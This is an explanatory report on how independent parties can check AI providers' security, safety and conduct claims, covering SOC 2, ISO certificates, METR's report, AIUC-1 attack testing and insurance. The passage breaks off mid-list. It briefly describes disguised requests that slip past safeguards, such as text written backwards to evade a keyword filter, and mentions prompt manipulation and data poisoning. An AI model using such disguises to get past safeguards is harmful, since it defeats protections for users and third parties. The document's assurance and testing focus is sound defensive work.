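# Third-party assurance of AI model providers' claims about security and safety

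## What is being claimed and what it means to vouch for it

In third-party assurance, an independent party examines someone else's claim and reports, with reasons, whether the evidence supports it. Accountants developed the practice for company finances and later extended it to environmental reporting and computer security. AI model providers, the companies that build large AI models and sell access to them, now claim that they protect their customers' data, that their models resist misuse, and that they follow their own safety rules. Buyers, insurers and regulators would like someone to check these claims in the same way.

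The main international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board wrote for accountants and other practitioners. Under its definition, the practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that will raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the thing examined. That conclusion can go against the company that asked for it. Governments often use "assurance" more loosely. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes AI assurance as a means of demonstrating that AI systems are trustworthy, which seems to presume that they are.

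### Three claims and three parties

Take an invented company, Marlow, which sells access over the internet to a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text. On its website Marlow makes three claims:

- "We encrypt customer prompts and log all access to them." This is an infrastructure claim, about the computers, networks and staff access around the model.
- "Our safeguards block harmful requests, even disguised ones." This is a behaviour claim, about what the model and its filters do.
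- "We release no model without a safety review." This is a conduct claim, about what the company does.

A hospital is considering using Marlow's model to summarise patient letters. The hospital is the relying party because it will act on the assurer's report. Marlow is the provider and is responsible for what the assurer examines. IAASB's rules bar the assurer from being either the provider or the relying party.

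Without an assurer, the hospital could check little of what Marlow claims. It can confirm that its own connection to Marlow is encrypted, but it cannot see how Marlow stores the prompts afterwards or which employees open them. It could send a few hundred disguised requests to the public product and learn something about the version running that week. It would find almost no evidence outside the company for checking the conduct claim. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a company's tests, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They argue that publishing more would only partly help, since some details are legitimately confidential and many take an expert to interpret. Having every customer repeat the same investigation would also be wasteful.

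ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the international standards bodies use, classifies checks by who performs them. Marlow checking itself is a first-party activity, even if it hires a consultant and controls the work. A check by the hospital is a second-party activity because the hospital has a user's interest in the result. Only a body that is independent of Marlow and has no such interest counts as a third party. The definition allows Marlow to pay that body.

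### Evaluation, verification, audit, attestation, certification

Writers on AI use these words inconsistently. *AI assessments* (2025), a joint paper by the accountancy body ACCA and the accounting firm EY, found policy texts that treat "assurance", "audit", "certification" and "verification" as interchangeable, and uses of "audit" that include investigative journalism. The Center for Audit Quality (2022) notes that a contract may call for an "audit" without specifying which service the accountant should perform. That service could be an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the accountant carries out a list of steps and reports the results without an overall conclusion. The IAASB does not count this as assurance. A hospital whose contract with Marlow says "annual audit" could therefore receive a list of findings and no opinion.

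The table shows what readers should understand each word to mean. The entries for evaluation and verification draw on Brundage and colleagues, and those for audit and certification draw on ISO/IEC.

| Activity | What the checker does | What the reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measures or describes some property of a model, a system or a company | How it performed under the conditions of that test, but not whether the performance is good enough |
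| Verification | Confirms whether one specific claim is true | That the claim held for the events or results examined |
| Audit | Gathers evidence systematically and compares it with requirements that someone set beforehand | How far the company or system met those requirements |
| Attestation | As an accountant, gives an opinion on a company's statement about its own system | Whether the statement is fair, at a stated level of assurance |
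| Certification | As an independent body, decides whether an organisation or product meets a published standard | That it met the standard's requirements, and nothing beyond them |

"Attestation" has a broader meaning in ISO/IEC's vocabulary than in accounting. ISO/IEC uses it for any formal statement that something meets its requirements, including one a company issues about itself, and uses "certification" for the third-party kind. Buyers of online services usually encounter the accountants' sense, because SOC 2, the US accountants' report on a service company's controls, uses it.

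Certification misleads readers who mistake what the standard covers. Providers can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Brown (2026) explains in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that such a certificate shows that the organisation runs the required kind of management system. It does not show how any model behaves. If Marlow held one, the hospital would learn something relevant to the conduct claim but almost nothing about disguised requests.

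### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance conclusions come in two strengths. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion outright. An opinion on Marlow's infrastructure claim, adapted from the IAASB's model wording, might read: "In our opinion, Marlow encrypted customer prompts and logged access to them, in all material respects, from 1 January to 30 June."

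For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion, does less work, and reports only whether they found a problem: "On the basis of our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Marlow failed to encrypt customer prompts or log access to them, in all material respects." The double negative is deliberate, because the practitioner is not stating that Marlow did these things.

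In both versions, "in all material respects" means that the opinion still holds if there are errors too small to affect a reader's decision, such as one lost log entry, but not if a whole month of entries is missing.

In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner may rely on questioning staff and looking for odd patterns in the records, sample fewer items, and do little or no testing of controls (rules, processes or mechanisms meant to prevent or detect a particular failure). In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner has to confirm that a control is in place by means other than asking staff, and has to test that it worked wherever the conclusion depends on it. US accountants call the reasonable assurance engagement an examination and the limited one a review. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*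 (2026) explains that the two differ in the amount of evidence the accountant needs, not the kind, and that questioning staff is not enough on its own even in a review. Brundage and colleagues also use "limited" for the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, a scale for audits of leading AI companies.

A practitioner who finds a problem changes the conclusion. A qualified conclusion means that the practitioner accepts the company's statement "except for" a matter described in the report. An adverse conclusion means that the practitioner rejects the statement, and a disclaimer means that the practitioner could not get enough evidence to reach a conclusion. Any of these can appear in a document titled "independent assurance report", so the hospital learns very little from the existence of a report until it reads the conclusion.

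### The parts of a conclusion

Any assurance conclusion needs a subject matter, criteria to judge it by, evidence, a scope, a date and an opinion. These are fairly easy to specify for Marlow's infrastructure claim. The subject matter is the storage systems and access records. The criteria could be that every stored prompt is encrypted with a named method and that a log entry is made each time an employee opens one. For evidence, the assurer can inspect system settings and compare a sample of log entries with staff records. The scope might be Marlow's main service in two named data centres, and the date might be the six months ending on 30 June. The opinion is the sentence about encryption and logging quoted above. Two competent assurers working separately would probably reach the same answer, which is roughly what IAASB means when it requires criteria to be reliable.

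Scope and date deserve more attention than they usually get. The scope statement in a report or certificate identifies the systems, criteria, locations and dates the assurer examined. If Marlow also runs a cheap trial product on other machines, a clean opinion on the main service is no evidence about the trial. The IAASB advises practitioners to consider whether a company has put forward its better parts and left out worse, more significant ones. It also suggests that a report on controls may need to warn readers that past effectiveness is not relevant to future periods, since conditions change and compliance can slip. After signing the report, the practitioner has no duty to keep examining the subject.

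The behaviour claim is too vague to give an assurer usable criteria. "Our safeguards block harmful requests, even disguised ones" does not specify which requests are harmful, whether a half-answer counts as a block, which disguises Marlow means, or how often the safeguards must succeed. IAASB excludes vague descriptions of expectations from the criteria an assurer may use. Brown similarly says that nobody can audit "the system is fair", but an assurer can audit a claim that selection rates across groups stay within a defined tolerance. ACCA and EY warn that vague criteria may make it difficult to provide assurance at all.

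One could read Marlow's claim literally, as covering every harmful request, every time. A single failure would then refute it, and two features of language models make such a failure very hard to rule out.

### Chance and disguise

Engineers call a language model probabilistic because chance plays a part in what it writes. The model produces text one small piece at a time, computing a probability for every piece in its vocabulary at each step, and the software picks one. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris", but after "For dinner we had" it spreads over hundreds of dishes, so two runs may well differ. A setting called temperature controls how widely the probability spreads. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains that a low temperature makes likely words even more likely, while a high one gives unlikely words a real chance.

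A model's answers can vary between runs even at temperature zero, where the software should always choose the likeliest piece of text. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atil et al., 2025) tested five models hosted online and configured to be deterministic, running each one ten times on eight tasks. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs. Testers also cannot always choose the temperature. Future AGI, a software vendor, reports that Anthropic's recent Claude models accept only the default temperature and that OpenAI's GPT-6 models do not support the setting while reasoning is switched on.

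When Marlow's model refuses a harmful request, the tester has seen only one of the model's possible responses. The same request might get through on the fortieth attempt. The tester can honestly report the share of attempts that were blocked, but needs statistics to say how far that share supports a general claim.

Obfuscated inputs add to the difficulty. These are requests whose meaning the sender has hidden to get past the safeguards, by encoding them, altering the spelling or burying them in other text. Suppose a bakery uses Marlow's model to chat with customers and wants to keep its walnut cake recipe secret. A filter that looks for the words "walnut cake recipe" stops the plain question, but it may miss those words written backwards, which the model can still understand. Nobody can list all such disguises in advance. Even accidental changes matter a little. OpenAI's help page *Why am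 I getting different completions on Playground vs the API* warns that one extra space or hidden character can produce a different output.

An assurer can assess the behaviour claim once someone states a threshold. Marlow might restate it like this, with invented figures: "We sent version 4 of our model 1,000 harmful requests from a published list. We put each request in ten specified disguises and sent each disguised version five times. The safeguards let through no more than one attempt in a hundred." The restated claim gives the assurer criteria, and a second assurer could repeat the work. The hospital can decide whether one in a hundred is tolerable for its purposes, and can see that the claim covers only those ten disguises.

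Someone has to choose the figure, and Marlow would prefer one it already meets. IAASB considers an engagement more likely to serve a rational purpose if the people who will rely on the report helped to select the criteria. It presumes that criteria from law or recognised expert bodies are suitable, but the practitioner has to judge whether criteria written for a single engagement are. Brown reports that most criteria for AI systems are still written this way. His main evidence is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits that the European Commission modelled on IAASB's standard. Auditors coped with questions about process, such as whether a platform had a risk management procedure. But they largely lacked suitable criteria for how the algorithms behaved, and each firm wrote its own from the text of the law. Brown's company, BABL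 AI, had lobbied for the use of the standard, so his conclusion that the framework held up deserves some caution. His admission that criteria were lacking is easier to believe because it runs against that interest.

The conduct claim falls between the other two. Reviews leave minutes and sign-offs that an assurer can inspect, but Marlow must first define "release" and "safety review". If "release" means sale to the public, a model that only Marlow's own staff use never needs a review. If any meeting counts as a review, the claim can be true even if nobody assessed the model's safety. The assurer also needs a complete list of releases, because a release that skipped review would have no review records to inspect.

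### Four views and where they part

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about which kind of checking to trust. Some would rely on standard security audits such as SOC 2, which suit infrastructure claims and which buyers already know how to read. Others worry about the behaviour claim, so they want certificates that a provider can earn and keep only by undergoing repeated attack tests. A third group, including Brundage and colleagues, wants auditors to have deep access to the company's systems, records and staff. Sceptics hold that assurers of any kind promise more than they can show.

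They disagree on five points: whether fixed controls can describe a probabilistic model, how anyone can test resistance to disguises that attackers haven't invented yet, how much an assurer needs to see, how long a result remains valid after the provider changes its model, and who should pay and supervise the assurer.

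## The case for relying on standard security audits

People who would rely on standard security audits point out that most of what protects a customer's data at a company like Marlow is ordinary computing. Staff log in, databases store prompts, engineers change code, and somebody has to close the account of an employee who leaves. If the hospital's patient letters leak, the cause could well be a stolen password or a badly configured database, and neither has anything to do with how the model picks its words. The audit firm Schellman, in *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), argues that AI systems have log-ins, access controls and infrastructure like any other software, so its examiners would assess their security and privacy in much the same way. (The AICPA is the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' body that writes the rules for SOC 2.)

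The profession has also had to repair this kind of report once before. In *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, the security executive Zeltser traces SOC 2 to SAS 70, a 1992 standard under which accountants reported on controls at service companies that could affect their customers' financial statements. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made US companies accountable for their suppliers' controls, providers began to market SAS 70 reports as proof of security. But the standard contained no security criteria, and auditors examined only the controls the provider put forward. From 2010 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with a family of reports. For SOC 2, the report meant for security, the AICPA set the criteria itself and required the provider's management to sign a written statement.

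Buyers now expect a security audit report. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes SOC 2 as critical to how companies manage supplier risk. Eric Ratcliffe of the audit firm 360 Advanced told Silver and Lazzarotti, in *We Get Privacy*, that his own firm hires a competitor to examine it every year. One report can serve every customer, so they don't each have to investigate the same provider.

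The more ambitious argument is that standard audits can also cover the model. Baker Tilly, another accounting firm, suggests that a provider add AI controls to its existing SOC 2 set: train only on approved data, test each model for accuracy, bias and errors before deploying it, record every update, and log faulty outputs. An auditor could check that Marlow did all this and would not have to judge the model's answers. FEI (2026), an association of finance executives, took a similar approach to AI used in financial reporting. Its framework relies on human review and on comparing outputs with results known to be correct, rather than on examining the AI's inner workings.

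Schellman advises against using AI to support financial statements directly, because those statements need the right answer every time and an AI system often gives a "best guess". Auditors who take this view will vouch for the controls around a model but not for its output. They also sell SOC 2 examinations, so they gain if buyers accept the framework for AI. Their point about ordinary computing is still a good one, and a reader can test it on a real report.

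### The parts of a SOC 2 report

Most companies give their SOC 2 reports only to customers who ask, but METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published one on its website. METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It does not provide models itself, but it holds model providers' secrets, sometimes including the existence of an unreleased model, so providers have good reason to ask how it protects that information. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a Type 1 report, which covers the design of controls on a single date, in this case 1 August 2025. The audit firm Insight Assurance examined the platform on which METR runs its evaluations.

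**Management's assertion** is a one-page statement in which METR's management confirms, to the best of its knowledge and belief, that its description of the platform is fair and that its controls were suitably designed. Insight Assurance gives its opinion on this statement.

**The system description** is METR's own account of its servers, software, staff, data and procedures. Some of it is boilerplate, but much is specific. METR commits to closing departing staff's access and installing critical security patches within three days, and to reviewing access rights every quarter. The auditor compares this account with the description criteria, the AICPA's list of what a provider must disclose about its system. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) distinguishes these from the Trust Services Criteria, which managers and auditors use to evaluate the controls.

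The Trust Services Criteria fall into five categories. Security is the foundation of every SOC 2 examination, as Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* explains, and the provider can add the other four depending on what it sells and promises:

- **Security:** the system keeps out people who have no right to be in it.
- **Availability:** customers can use the system when the provider promised they could.
- **Processing integrity:** the system processes data completely, accurately, on time and with authorisation.
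- **Confidentiality:** the provider protects information that it has agreed to keep confidential.
- **Privacy:** the provider collects, uses and deletes personal information as it said it would.

A criterion sets out an outcome, and the company chooses controls meant to produce it. For example, METR meets the criterion on commitment to integrity and ethical values with background checks, a code of conduct, confidentiality agreements for employees and contractors, and yearly performance reviews. The AICPA also publishes "points of focus" to consider when choosing controls for each criterion, but a company does not have to cover them all. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion.

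**Tests of controls** appear only in a Type 2 report, which also covers how the controls operated over a period. METR's report lists controls without test results. In a Type 2 report on Marlow, the auditor would also describe how they tested each control and what they found. One entry might read: "Control: Marlow closes leavers' accounts within three days. Test: we compared personnel records with account records for 25 leavers. Result: one account stayed open for eleven days."

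That late closure is an **exception**, a case in which a control did not work as described. To decide whether it changes the opinion, the auditor considers how serious it was, whether another control covered the gap, and whether Marlow still met the criterion. A report with a clean opinion can therefore contain several exceptions, and the hospital should look for them. The eleven days would matter a lot if the former employee could open stored prompts, and much less if the account gave access to nothing sensitive.

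In the opinion in METR's report, Insight Assurance concludes that, in all material respects, METR described its platform properly and that the controls were suitably designed to give reasonable assurance that METR would keep its commitments. METR set those commitments itself, and they include encrypting customer data, scanning for weaknesses, and hiring or assigning people to attempt break-ins. An auditor of Marlow would also work from what Marlow had promised its customers, so the hospital needs to read those promises before it can judge how useful the opinion is.

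The audit report states its limits briefly, and they are easy to skip. People make mistakes and get around controls, conditions change, and a description written for many readers may leave out something that matters to one of them. Anyone can download the report, but the auditor restricts its use to METR's management, current and prospective users and business partners, and regulators, provided they understand internal controls and the service.

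### Type 1 and Type 2

A Type 1 examination checks whether security controls are in place and suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 examination also checks whether those controls worked over a period of months.

For example, the Type 1 auditor could establish that METR had adopted its three-day rule for closing leavers' accounts, that someone was responsible for the rule, and that it would deal with the risk if people followed it. The auditor concluded only that METR's controls would do their job "if its controls operated effectively". Checking whether METR actually closed accounts on time would require a Type 2 examination.

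Marlow claims to log all access to customer prompts, which is a statement about what happens every day. A Type 1 report would show the hospital that Marlow had a sensible logging system on the date examined. The hospital needs a Type 2 report for evidence that the system kept working. If a young company has no history to test, a Type 1 report is a reasonable first step.

A buyer who skims METR's report could mistake it for a Type 2 report. One introductory passage refers to controls "throughout the period August 1, 2025", which is Type 2 wording even though the date is a single day. The title and the opinion make clear that the report is Type 1.

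### How to read a scope statement

The hospital should settle five matters before it gives any weight to the opinion. METR's report has an answer to each.

| Part of the scope | METR's report | What the hospital should check in Marlow's |
|---|---|---|
| Product boundary | The production evaluation platform, without developers' test areas | Does it name the product we are buying? |
| Criteria chosen | Security only | Did Marlow add confidentiality and privacy? |
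| Date or period | 1 August 2025 | Which months does it cover, and how recent are they? |
| Suppliers carved out | Amazon Web Services | Who runs the machines, and who has audited them? |
| Duties left to the customer | None | What must we do for the controls to work? |

METR's product boundary includes the servers that run evaluations, the databases that hold results, and the tools that support them. It excludes "developer sandboxes", where engineers try things out, and accounts not used for the live service. If an engineer copied confidential results into a sandbox, the auditor's opinion would not cover what happened to them next. A model provider could similarly include the service its customers use and exclude the machines on which it trains new models. That might not trouble a hospital that uses the service, but it would matter to a government worried about the theft of an unreleased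 model.

A company that handles patient letters could obtain a clean audit report that covers only the security criteria. The auditor would then have examined who could access the system, but not whether the company used and deleted personal information as it had promised.

Insight Assurance signed METR's report on 16 December 2025, four and a half months after the date it examined. METR discloses that it moved its main internal service from an older evaluation tool to a newer one between those dates. A reader who looked only at the signature date would have thought the evidence was more recent than it was.

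METR rents its computers from Amazon Web Services, and its auditor excluded Amazon's services from the examination. In its description, METR assumes that Amazon guards the data centres and destroys old equipment, but does not explain how Amazon does so. METR reviews Amazon's own SOC 2 report every year, and a careful customer might want to do the same.

Carve-outs can also exclude the model from an audit. Suppose a software company builds a tool that uses Marlow's model to summarise patient letters. The company can carve out Marlow as a supplier, just as METR carved out Amazon. A hospital using the tool could then have a clean report that covers none of the machines where the model processes its letters.

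**Customer duties.** A provider's controls often depend on the customer's actions. Marlow might require the hospital to keep its access keys secret and close the accounts of staff who leave. If the hospital left a departed doctor's account open, someone could misuse it even though Marlow's controls worked exactly as the auditor described. METR's report is unusual in assigning no such duties.

### What ISO certificates add

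Providers usually list two ISO standards alongside SOC 2. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, which is the set of policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to manage its security. ISO/IEC 42001 takes the same approach to AI, requiring an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibility for them, and keep checking and improving how it manages them.

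For both standards, a certification body examines the management system and issues a certificate with a short scope description. The organisation lists the controls it has adopted, and justifies leaving others out, in a separate "statement of applicability". A buyer who has only the certificate sees neither the controls nor any test results. A SOC 2 Type 2 report is a much better source for answering a specific question, such as whether Marlow logged access to prompts in May. The certificates are better evidence that somebody is in charge of security, or of AI risk, and reviews it regularly.

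### What large providers publish

Anthropic lists "SOC 2 Type I & Type II", "ISO 27001:2022 (Information Security Management)" and "ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management Systems)" on its help page about certifications. The first line of the page limits the article to "our commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API" (the API lets other companies' software use the model). Anthropic directs readers to a separate page for the free version and personal subscriptions.

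Two people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may have different assurance depending on which account they logged in with. The tool falls outside the commercial list when someone uses it through a personal subscription. However, *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), from TX-RAMP, the scheme through which Texas approves cloud services for its state agencies, includes Claude Code as one way of using Claude for Enterprise.

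The Texas document also says Claude for Enterprise is hosted in a production environment that has had a SOC 2 Type II assessment. Buyers should read such wording closely, because a product can run in an assessed environment even if the auditor never examined some of its features, such as the setting that controls how long it keeps data. The system description in the SOC 2 report would show what the assessment covered and which criteria Anthropic chose. Published summaries differ on the criteria. Timewell's compliance guide lists all five categories and a twelve-month period, while other summaries list fewer categories.

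OpenAI's SOC 2 report for January to June 2025 has a similar scope. It covers the API platform and the Enterprise, Edu and Team versions of ChatGPT, which are all products for organisations. If a doctor pastes a patient letter into a personal account, the report that the hospital's buyers read may not cover that use.

Anthropic says that Schellman's certification arm, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited, issued its ISO 42001 certificate. Accreditation means that another organisation has checked the certifier's competence, but it does not widen what the certificate covers.

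If Marlow held all three documents, with its main product in scope, they would support its claims to very different degrees.

| Document | "We encrypt prompts and log access" | "Our safeguards block disguised harmful requests" | "We release no model without a safety review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Strong support, if the controls listed include encryption and logging | None for the result; at most, evidence that Marlow ran a test | Some support, if the review is one of the controls listed |
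| ISO 27001 | Indirect support: Marlow manages its security systematically | None | Very little |
| ISO 42001 | Very little | None for the result | Indirect support: Marlow has a process for assessing AI risks |

The middle column is the weak one. Marlow could list a control such as "we test every model with disguised requests before release", and the auditor could confirm that the tests took place. If the control included no pass mark, its models could fail half the tests and Marlow would still have operated the control as written. A pass mark would help, but Marlow would choose both the mark and the requests.

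### Two clean reports, two sets of controls

Zeltser objects that SOC 2 still lets the provider decide which systems the report covers and how its controls meet each criterion. Two AI companies can therefore do rather different work to get equally clean reports.

The criteria require both Marlow and an invented rival, Tern, to authorise, test and approve changes to their systems. Marlow counts a new version of its model as a change, so nobody can release one until a second person has reviewed the results of its attack tests. Tern applies the rule only to its software code, and its researchers swap one model for another through a setting that needs no approval. Tern's auditor might object, but might also accept that controls over code are enough, particularly if Tern's description barely mentions the models. If the auditor accepts this, both companies could put the same SOC 2 badge on their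 websites.

Defenders of SOC 2 can reply that this flexibility is deliberate. Baker Tilly notes that the criteria state what a company must achieve and let it choose how. A fixed list of controls would suit some companies badly and soon go out of date. Each company's SOC 2 report also lists its controls, so a buyer can compare Marlow's with Tern's.

That reply holds for a buyer who obtains both full reports and has someone able to compare them, but not for one who only checks that a provider has a SOC 2 report. Zeltser thinks passing that check has become the goal for many companies, and he adds that auditors who work fast and please their clients tend to win repeat business. The flexibility would do less harm if the criteria covered AI models.

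### The AICPA's proposals of autumn 2026

The current criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA last revised their points of focus in 2022. In October 2026 it proposed a replacement. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the draft would merge overlapping criteria, drop some that are no longer needed, and add requirements where the AICPA thinks an area needs more attention. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If approved, the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, and companies could adopt them earlier. Most buyers would probably not see reports based on them before 2028.

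New points of focus would cover AI governance, model monitoring and training data management. Others would cover "prompt manipulation" (wording an input so that the model does something it should not) and data poisoning (an attacker tampering with training data to change what a model learns). The draft also covers the disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions.

This would make Tern's position harder to defend. An auditor given a point of focus on model monitoring has a reason to ask how models get into the product and who monitors them afterwards. Prompt manipulation is closest to Marlow's behaviour claim because it includes disguised requests.

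But the AI topics Umesh reports are points of focus, and the current guidance doesn't require a company's controls to address every one. None of them sets a standard for performance, such as a maximum attack success rate (the share of attempts that get the forbidden result), or a set of attacks that every provider must be tested against. Marlow could address prompt manipulation by installing a filter and reviewing it each quarter, and an auditor could confirm that it did both without learning how many disguised requests got through.

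In November the AICPA followed with a proposal to update the description criteria (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). These criteria get less attention than the Trust Services Criteria, but they may matter just as much for AI because they govern what a provider must tell its readers. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* includes management's description among the parts of a report that a company's use of AI may affect. The hospital would benefit greatly if Marlow had to name the model versions and safeguards in scope and disclose any change to them during the period. It could then at least tell whether the model it uses today existed at the time of the audit.

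The AICPA does not seem to expect SOC 2 to be enough on its own. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA is working with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to pilot a separate certification for AI systems and agents, and plans a full launch in early 2027.

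## The case for certificates that require repeated attack tests

The AICPA's partner in that pilot, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), issues certificates for AI products and sells insurance linked to them. It wants to fill the gap SOC 2 leaves around claims like Marlow's about disguised requests. AIUC keeps the usual parts of certification, including a published standard and an outside auditor, and adds attack tests that a company must keep repeating.

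The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry body, has moved more cautiously in the same direction by writing AI controls for auditors to check. Insurers have reason to want tests too, because they have few past claims from AI failures and need another way to predict losses.

Schellman, which made the case for ordinary security audits in 2023, now also sells this kind of work. In February, Schellman (2026) announced that it was the first authorised auditor for AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, and recommended the standard as a technical complement to ISO 42001.

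### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to certify AI agents, which are programs in which a language model can take actions as well as write text. A tool that summarises patient letters would become an agent if it could also open medical records and book appointments. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the company applying for the certificate decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. Buyers need to read the scope as carefully as they would in a SOC 2 report.

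AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), includes the July 2026 text of the standard. The standard has 51 requirements in force across six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Example | Outside tests, at least every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another | None |
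| Security | 10 | Filter inputs in real time | Resistance to attack inputs |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent high-risk advice | Harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, and risks the customer defines |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict which tools the agent can use | Invented facts and unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Name who approves each kind of change | None |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | None |

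Six of the 51 requirements call for outside tests. Most of the others resemble SOC 2 controls, and an auditor can check them by reading policies, settings and logs. A few are optional, including one on flagging high-risk outputs for human review. AIUC is stricter than SOC 2 about changes to the model. It expects a company to require formal approval when it switches models, materially changes the agent's standing instructions, or adds or removes a safeguard. Under that standard, Tern, Marlow's rival, could not treat a change of model as a setting that needs no approval.

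AIUC uses the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund to show how audit and testing fit together. The auditor reviews the log of the agent's actions and the settings that limit which payment tools it can use and how much it can spend. A tester then tries to make the agent act outside those limits. The report records the standard the agent had to meet, what the tester found, and the result of any retest. The company that deploys the agent decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

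AIUC currently runs the tests itself, and accredited audit firms do the rest of the assessment. Sensiba (2026), one of those firms, says its auditors review the agent's live code, configuration and logs while AIUC sends the agent thousands of attack prompts. AIUC reviews the combined evidence and issues the certificate. Fin, which makes a certified customer service agent, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate is valid for twelve months and that the holder must undergo technical testing at least every three months to keep it. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

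### What counts as a pass

AIUC's published requirements and controls set no maximum attack success rate. They call for companies to record test results, fix problems on a timetable based on severity, and track the fixes. Promotional accounts make the result sound more definite. The notes to a podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, *AIUC-1*, present the tests as simply pass or fail, while *What is AIUC-1*, by ElevenLabs, a certified maker of voice agents, describes pass and fail rates for each category of risk.

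Both descriptions could be accurate if AIUC applies a threshold to each rate, but a buyer cannot look up that threshold in the standard. Two agents might therefore hold the same certificate even though attacks succeed against one several times as often as against the other. The rates would be more useful to the hospital than the certificate, so it should ask for them, along with the number of attempts behind each rate and the version of the agent that AIUC tested.

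### Why insurers want the results

ElevenLabs was the first company to take out insurance backed by an AIUC-1 certificate. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that the certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, modelled on documented incidents, which gave insurers the risk profile they needed. The policy can cover losses such as those caused by an agent giving a customer incorrect information.

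An insurer would want more than a list of controls because its expected losses depend on how often attacks succeed. Suppose people make 2,000 serious attempts a year to trick an agent into paying refunds, 1% succeed, and each success costs $500. The expected annual loss is 2,000 × 0.01 × $500, or $10,000. A better filter that halves the success rate would cut the expected loss to $5,000, and the insurer could charge less. The insurer can't get the success rate from a report that shows only that the company has a filter.

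Attack tests measure only how often attacks succeed, not how often attackers will try or how much each success will cost. The measured rate is a good guide only if the simulations resemble real attacks. Insurers will learn the other figures slowly, from claims. For now, 5,000 simulations are a partial substitute for the loss records that insurers have for cars or houses.

Supporters also argue that insurance gives the insurer a financial reason to judge the risk correctly, because an insurer that underestimates an agent's failures pays for the mistake. The consultant Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, writes that "the premium becomes the audit". This incentive works best for losses that the policy covers. If someone used a disguised request to get Marlow's model to help with an attack on a stranger, the stranger might never trace the harm to Marlow or make a claim. Marlow's premium could then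 stay low even though its safeguards had failed badly. Neely advises company directors to ask what the insurer has excluded.

### The AICPA and AIUC offering

The AICPA and AIUC announced their joint certification in October. They present it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

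The two parts cover different failures. If the hospital buys an agent that reads patient letters, the SOC 2 examination would cover whether the company's staff can open stored letters without permission, and AIUC-1 would cover whether an outsider can trick the agent into revealing one. Companies already collect both kinds of evidence separately. In May, Fieldguide (2026), whose agents help accountants carry out audits, added an AIUC-1 certificate to its SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 42001 certificate.

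Combining them should save work, since both deal with access rights, encryption and logging. It could also lead buyers to read too much into the accountant's opinion. An accountant might give an opinion on the company's controls and attach AIUC's test results, or might also take responsibility for checking how AIUC obtained those results, which would be much stronger evidence. The hospital would also need to confirm that both parts cover the same agent.

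### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix fits Marlow better than AIUC-1 does, because Marlow sells a model and AIUC-1 is for agents. The Alliance provides separate instructions for auditing companies that develop and train models. Version 1.1 of the Matrix has 247 control objectives, which state what a company should achieve, much like SOC 2 criteria. They cover 18 domains, from how a company manages audits to how it secures its software.

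The control closest to Marlow's claim about disguised requests is called "Input Validation". It requires a provider to check inputs for attack patterns and unwanted behaviour, and to filter, change or block them as necessary. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives the auditor six steps. Applied to Marlow, they would produce this evidence:

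1. **A document and signs that Marlow follows it.** The auditor reads Marlow's process for checking inputs and confirms that it covers manipulation through wording, code, images and different languages.
2. **A working mechanism.** The auditor verifies that the checks exist in the system and cover the main kinds of attack.
3. **Records of tests.** The auditor confirms that Marlow regularly carries out red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.
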